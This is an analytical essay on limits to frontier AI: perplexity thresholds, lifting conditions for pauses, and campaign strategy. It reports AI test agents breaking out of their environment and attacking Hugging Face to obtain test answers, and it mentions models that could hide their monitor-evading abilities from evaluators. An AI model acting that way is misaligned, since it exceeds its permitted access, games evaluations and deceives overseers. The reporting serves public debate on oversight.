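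Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the current proposal, because Altman and Brockman gave no level for the first threshold, but the threshold would become a real limit once somebody set a level and a test for it.

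The measure they favour is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors would learn from them where the company stood.

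Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss ignores what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems or writing working code. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

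Developers could also game the measure. Kaplan argued that they could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so avoid the limit with almost no drawback. Conceivably, they could hold back some kinds of text during pretraining and teach the same material later, so that an inspector who looked only at the loss would think the model was less advanced than it is.

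The last drawback is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also warned that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

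A cap could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' unreleased models, especially if a cap made those companies focus on everything except pretraining.

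Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, but they are harder to verify. For example, a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability when tested for it.

### Who decides, and what a rival can do

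The authors of these proposals have given quite different amounts of thought to how anyone would apply their lifting conditions.

| Condition | Who judges | By what test | If a competitor ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific consensus and public support** | Nobody named | None set | Not stated |
| **No threat of extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares)** | Governments in the treaty | None set | Military force as a last resort |
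| **Adequate safeguards (OpenAI's framework)** | OpenAI | Its own evaluations | OpenAI may relax its requirements |
| **Adequate safeguards (Anthropic since February 2026)** | Anthropic, with some outside review | Its risk reports | Anthropic need not pause |
| **Safeguards at each threshold (Altman and Brockman)** | Nobody named | Perplexity and whether people can monitor the model | Not stated |

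Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets no condition for lifting its prohibitions, but it has the clearest enforcement terms. Regulators and courts apply it, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lehane now asks Congress for mandatory rules too, arguing that voluntary commitments are no longer enough.

Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators do the judging. These are outsiders with an employee's access to the company, much like the supervisors regulators place inside banks. They would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators make broken commitments easier to detect, but checking and reporting don't give them the power to stop a training run.

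It takes little judgment to tell whether a developer has observed a fixed waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without people. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the period absurdly short and imagines that extremely dangerous AI might be six generations away. Six waits would total 84 days. Amodei presented the rule as an experiment and a first small step, but a wait of any length is a weak safeguard if it ends on schedule whatever the researchers find.

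Conditions concerning safety also differ in whether they allow development to continue while nobody knows if superintelligence can be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid development until scientists agree that it is safe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so his position allows development to continue in the meantime.

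Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) instead proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland says the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause could therefore end because of China's actions, before anyone had shown that superintelligence was safe.

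## Frontier AI: the arguments for a categorical and for a conditional case

Most people campaigning for limits on frontier AI have conditional objections, but they disagree about how to win support. Some want the public to regard building superintelligence as evil. Others want to ask for safeguards that governments and laboratories would find hard to refuse.

### Stigma as a substitute for law

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, predicted in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that public hostility would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He thought hostility could be "much more powerful in slowing AI" than even draconian regulation, because it would cut off what the industry needs.

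Researchers are used to prestige, and could move to well-paid jobs in gaming or cybersecurity if friends and relatives came to find their work shameful. Investors would avoid AI companies, as many already avoid tobacco and gambling, and banks, law firms and cloud providers would stop serving these companies. Laws would be easier to pass once people agreed on what was wrong, and easier to enforce because colleagues and relatives would report secret projects.

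In 2023 Miller took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington, he urged the audience to label superintelligence "Evil" and to ostracise anyone trying to build it.

His precedents are mixed. He wrote that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons and human cloning once the public was outraged. Many countries did ban cloning, but a proposed UN treaty against it failed. Chemical weapons were also something armies could do without. The foreign scientists who knew what He Jiankui was planning did not stop him, despite the stigma.

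Public feeling has moved in the direction Miller expected. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Investors have not followed, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls AI construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it could still come true.

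Stigma could also reduce caution inside the companies, because the researchers who mind being hated would probably leave first, and they may be the ones who argue for caution. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about being able to slow AI down. The signatories included five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. A campaign that condemned everyone who builds frontier AI would have to condemn the signatories too. Miller would probably accept that. In a reply to readers, he called it naive to have thought that supporting the right sort of AI development could steer the industry away from catastrophe.

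### Modified crops and the appeal to injustice

Campaigners who want to appeal to injustice point to Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and from 1999 the Union approved no new modified crops for several years.

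The protesters against modified food managed this without any casualties to point to. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped them, although neither involved modified food. They also had a villain, the seed company Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". AI protesters, by contrast, used slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high", and often blamed an arms race or capitalism in general. On this view, they should accuse company leaders of hypocrisy, for warning of extinction while building the technology, or of gambling with everyone's lives without asking.

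This accusation, like the demand for public consent, is about how the companies proceed, so someone who would welcome a safe superintelligence can make it sincerely. It may not win more support than a practical argument, since the two kinds of message were about equally persuasive in the experiments on surveillance and hiring.

The lessons campaigners drew for AI in 2023 are less certain than the history, because hardly anyone had studied AI protest groups by then. European governments could ban genetically modified crops on their own, whereas a lasting limit on AI would probably need an international agreement. Some of those governments also included Green parties, the crops had little geopolitical importance, and shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing them.

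AI protesters also lacked political allies in 2023, but have since gained some. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) describes a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centres, and similar proposals in at least twelve states. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

Scientists generally consider genetically modified crops safe, yet Europe rejected them. This shows that a stigma can stop a technology even when the stigma is undeserved, which should worry anyone who wants limits on AI to be based on evidence.

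### Demands that are hard to refuse

Other people who want to slow AI would rather copy the opponents of housebuilding. Since the 1940s, the Campaign to Protect Rural England has helped shape a planning system that gives permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions, without presenting itself as a campaign against houses. AI campaigners could demand independent audits, public risk reports and compensation for workers whom AI displaces. They could also demand that companies prove a model safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Supporters of this approach think it is easier to defend than a pause, and closer to the safe progress that most campaigners want.

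Polls give them some support. In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research, while 70% wanted AI regulated much as the FDA regulates medicines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

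A pause sounds more moderate when it has a condition attached. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". That was only somewhat less than the nearly three-quarters who supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Critics on both sides doubt that stopping AI is a good demand. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". Jacobin calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that relies on local opposition and red tape, and argues for democratic oversight instead. A reader commenting on *What happens after we stop AI* says that "Stop AI", like warnings about threats to democracy, offers voters nothing better than a slower decline.

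Defenders of blunter demands reply that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops said plainly what they opposed. The defenders also fear that modest rules would reassure the public before the danger had passed. Some add that extreme demands help moderate ones, and cite Britain, which adopted a 2050 target for net-zero emissions after the protest group Extinction Rebellion demanded 2025. But a radical agenda alone had no such effect in the experiments on radical factions.

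Signatories of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This shows that laboratories will accept a request for the means to slow down, though they could endorse it easily because it did not commit any company to slowing down. The request may still be a sensible first step. Astral Codex Ten argues that coordinating a slowdown would take a long time, so waiting until one is needed would be too late.

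### What carries over from earlier campaigns

Campaigners against blinding lasers and mines could argue that armies hardly needed them. AI in general has too many uses for that argument to work, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about it. Campaigners can still make the argument against superintelligence, since a limit on future systems would leave people the tools they already have. Miller told the Washington conference that the United States and China were "racing off a cliff", so neither would lose anything by stopping. If that is right, superintelligence is as dispensable as blinding lasers. But governments will accept this only if they believe that nobody could control superintelligence, so even a speech calling it evil depends on a conditional claim.

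A law against superintelligence needs a definition, and drafters have not found a good one. Stigma can spread without a definition, but it may then attach to the wrong target. Miller expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence to provoke a moral backlash. One reply to *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* objects that these are mostly misuses of narrow AI, "which is not where most of the danger actually lies", and predicts that the outrage will be misdirected. The September polling fits this worry, since Americans were much more concerned about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. Parliaments could respond by banning sexual chatbots without restricting the largest training runs.

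Conditional campaigners are also committed to dropping their objection if a company produces a sound safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is acceptably safe. They may also drop it if the safety case is unsound but convincing, and one such mistake might be catastrophic if the system is a superintelligence. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of unsafe systems. If they review ten unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

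A categorical objection would not lapse in this way. But it would also block a safe superintelligence that might cure people's diseases, and most campaigners don't want that. They could instead make the test harder to pass, but they would need to define one first. A comment on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* argues that anyone proposing a pause should say what would end it, and that the parties share no definition of acceptable AI behaviour. If campaigners don't propose a test, the companies will probably write it.

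### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no other effect on its customers' models, data or applications.

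The incident is far weaker evidence of injury than the hospital records that campaigners used against mines. It is much better evidence that AI agents can escape a closed test environment and attack outsiders without being told to. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to regulation.

Politicians cited the incident within days, though partly to support plans they already had. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep technical controls over powerful systems and report some serious incidents. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In September two other representatives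 introduced a bill on standards for AI agents, but Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond. Sanders went further and planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Public opinion barely changed after the break-in. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In October, three months after the break-in, 64% told a different pollster that AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls are not exactly comparable, but they would have shown a large shift. By contrast, British opposition to modified crops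 had risen by 18 points in three years without any comparable demonstration of danger.

People inside the laboratories seem to have reacted more strongly. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* links the two, because the signatories feared that automated research would produce systems that are hard to control. But Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, so the break-in added to a movement that had already begun.

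OpenAI responded with a technical fix, promising more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. If these measures work, campaigners can no longer cite the break-in as an example of what current testing allows, but they can still argue that containing an agent does not make it obedient.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Campaigners can quote this defence as an admission that the problem is not one company's carelessness.

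Surgeons who treated mine victims could publish their own records, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own failures. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the consumer group Public Citizen asks Congress to consider mandatory incident reporting. This modest rule could give campaigners their first reliable count of incidents. A rising count would support a conditional case much better than a single dramatic attack, and a falling count would weaken it.

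### Coalitions with different conditions

Early in 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates peak attendance at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a protest the previous summer. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march. PauseAI wants a pause in frontier AI development because it fears human extinction, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops.

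PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did "not agree on everything" but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". They had different reasons for this demand, so different things would satisfy them.

| Objection heard in London | What would probably meet it |
|---|---|
| **AI could cause human extinction** | Convincing evidence that people can control it |
| **Companies take artists' work** | Consent and payment |
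| **Data centres use too much water** | Other sites or better cooling |
| **Technology companies have too much power** | Binding public decisions, or breaking the companies up |
| **AI will crush human creativity** | Possibly nothing |

No single technical fix would satisfy everyone in a coalition like this, but it can lose members one group at a time. A company that paid illustrators and cooled its data centres without fresh water would address many of the marchers' objections without reducing the risk of extinction. One musician suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI. Regulators might well count medical research as legitimate, even if it used a model powerful enough to frighten PauseAI.

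Earlier attempts to bring these groups together had often failed. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, dismissed the fear of extinction as "corporate-funded junk science". The comment on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* reports that very few people in civil society organisations seemed concerned about extinction. People who object to present harms can hear talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies' products.

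Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners did not have to play the two concerns off against each other. The march is some evidence for this, but its 300 participants chose to attend a joint protest, so it does not show whether the wider groups can work together. Autonomous weapons may offer common ground, although banning them would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. Research by Social Change Lab found that these weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

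### Choosing a ground for its effect

Campaigners using either strategy may be tempted to give reasons that are not their own. Someone who wants AI stopped permanently may ask for safety tests, hoping that no company can pass them. Someone who would welcome superintelligence if it were safe may call it evil because the word moves people.

Campaigners can honestly choose which of their sincere reasons to stress, and every campaign does this. A fair test of their honesty is whether they would drop the demand if someone fully resolved the concern they stated. The housebuilding strategy passes if its supporters would accept a company that met their conditions, but not if the conditions are a disguised ban. The comparison with people who block houses by praising the countryside gives readers reason to suspect a disguised ban.

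Miller's Washington speech raised the same question about a moral message. He told conservatives that superintelligence would ruin marriage and religion as well as threaten survival, and he mocked the atheism of AI developers. When he published the text, a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the use of technology to surpass human limits, and thought the speech was manipulative if he didn't. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, was now agnostic and accepted modest genetic selection, but considered transhumanism dangerous where it welcomed the replacement of humanity. His objection was sincere but narrower than his audience may have understood. Another reader warned that presenting AI as a project of the left could lead liberals to support it.

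The honest message isn't always the moderate one. Another commenter on Miller's essay argued that misrepresenting the truth to steer the public does more harm than telling it, and that the truth was alarming enough. The commenter wanted campaigners to say openly that the laboratories aim to make most human work uneconomic. Other campaigners criticise colleagues who privately want to stop all work towards AGI but publicly ask only for transparency. Those colleagues can answer that transparency rules are achievable and useful in themselves, which is a good defence as long as they don't deny wanting more.

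A campaign that presented a categorical objection as conditional would lose its main bargaining advantage if it were exposed. A company has a reason to meet a safety condition only if it expects the objection to end once it does, and a government that learned the objection would continue would have little reason to negotiate. If a campaign insincerely called superintelligence evil and good evidence of safety then appeared, its leaders would have to reverse themselves in front of supporters who had joined because the objection was not supposed to depend on evidence.

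Suppose an honest message gives a campaign a 20% chance of success, while a disguised one gives it 25% if nobody exposes the disguise and 10% if someone does. With these invented figures, the disguise improves the campaign's chances only if the probability of exposure is below one in three. AI campaigners debate their messaging on public forums, where journalists and industry lobbyists can read it, so the real probability of exposure is probably higher than that.
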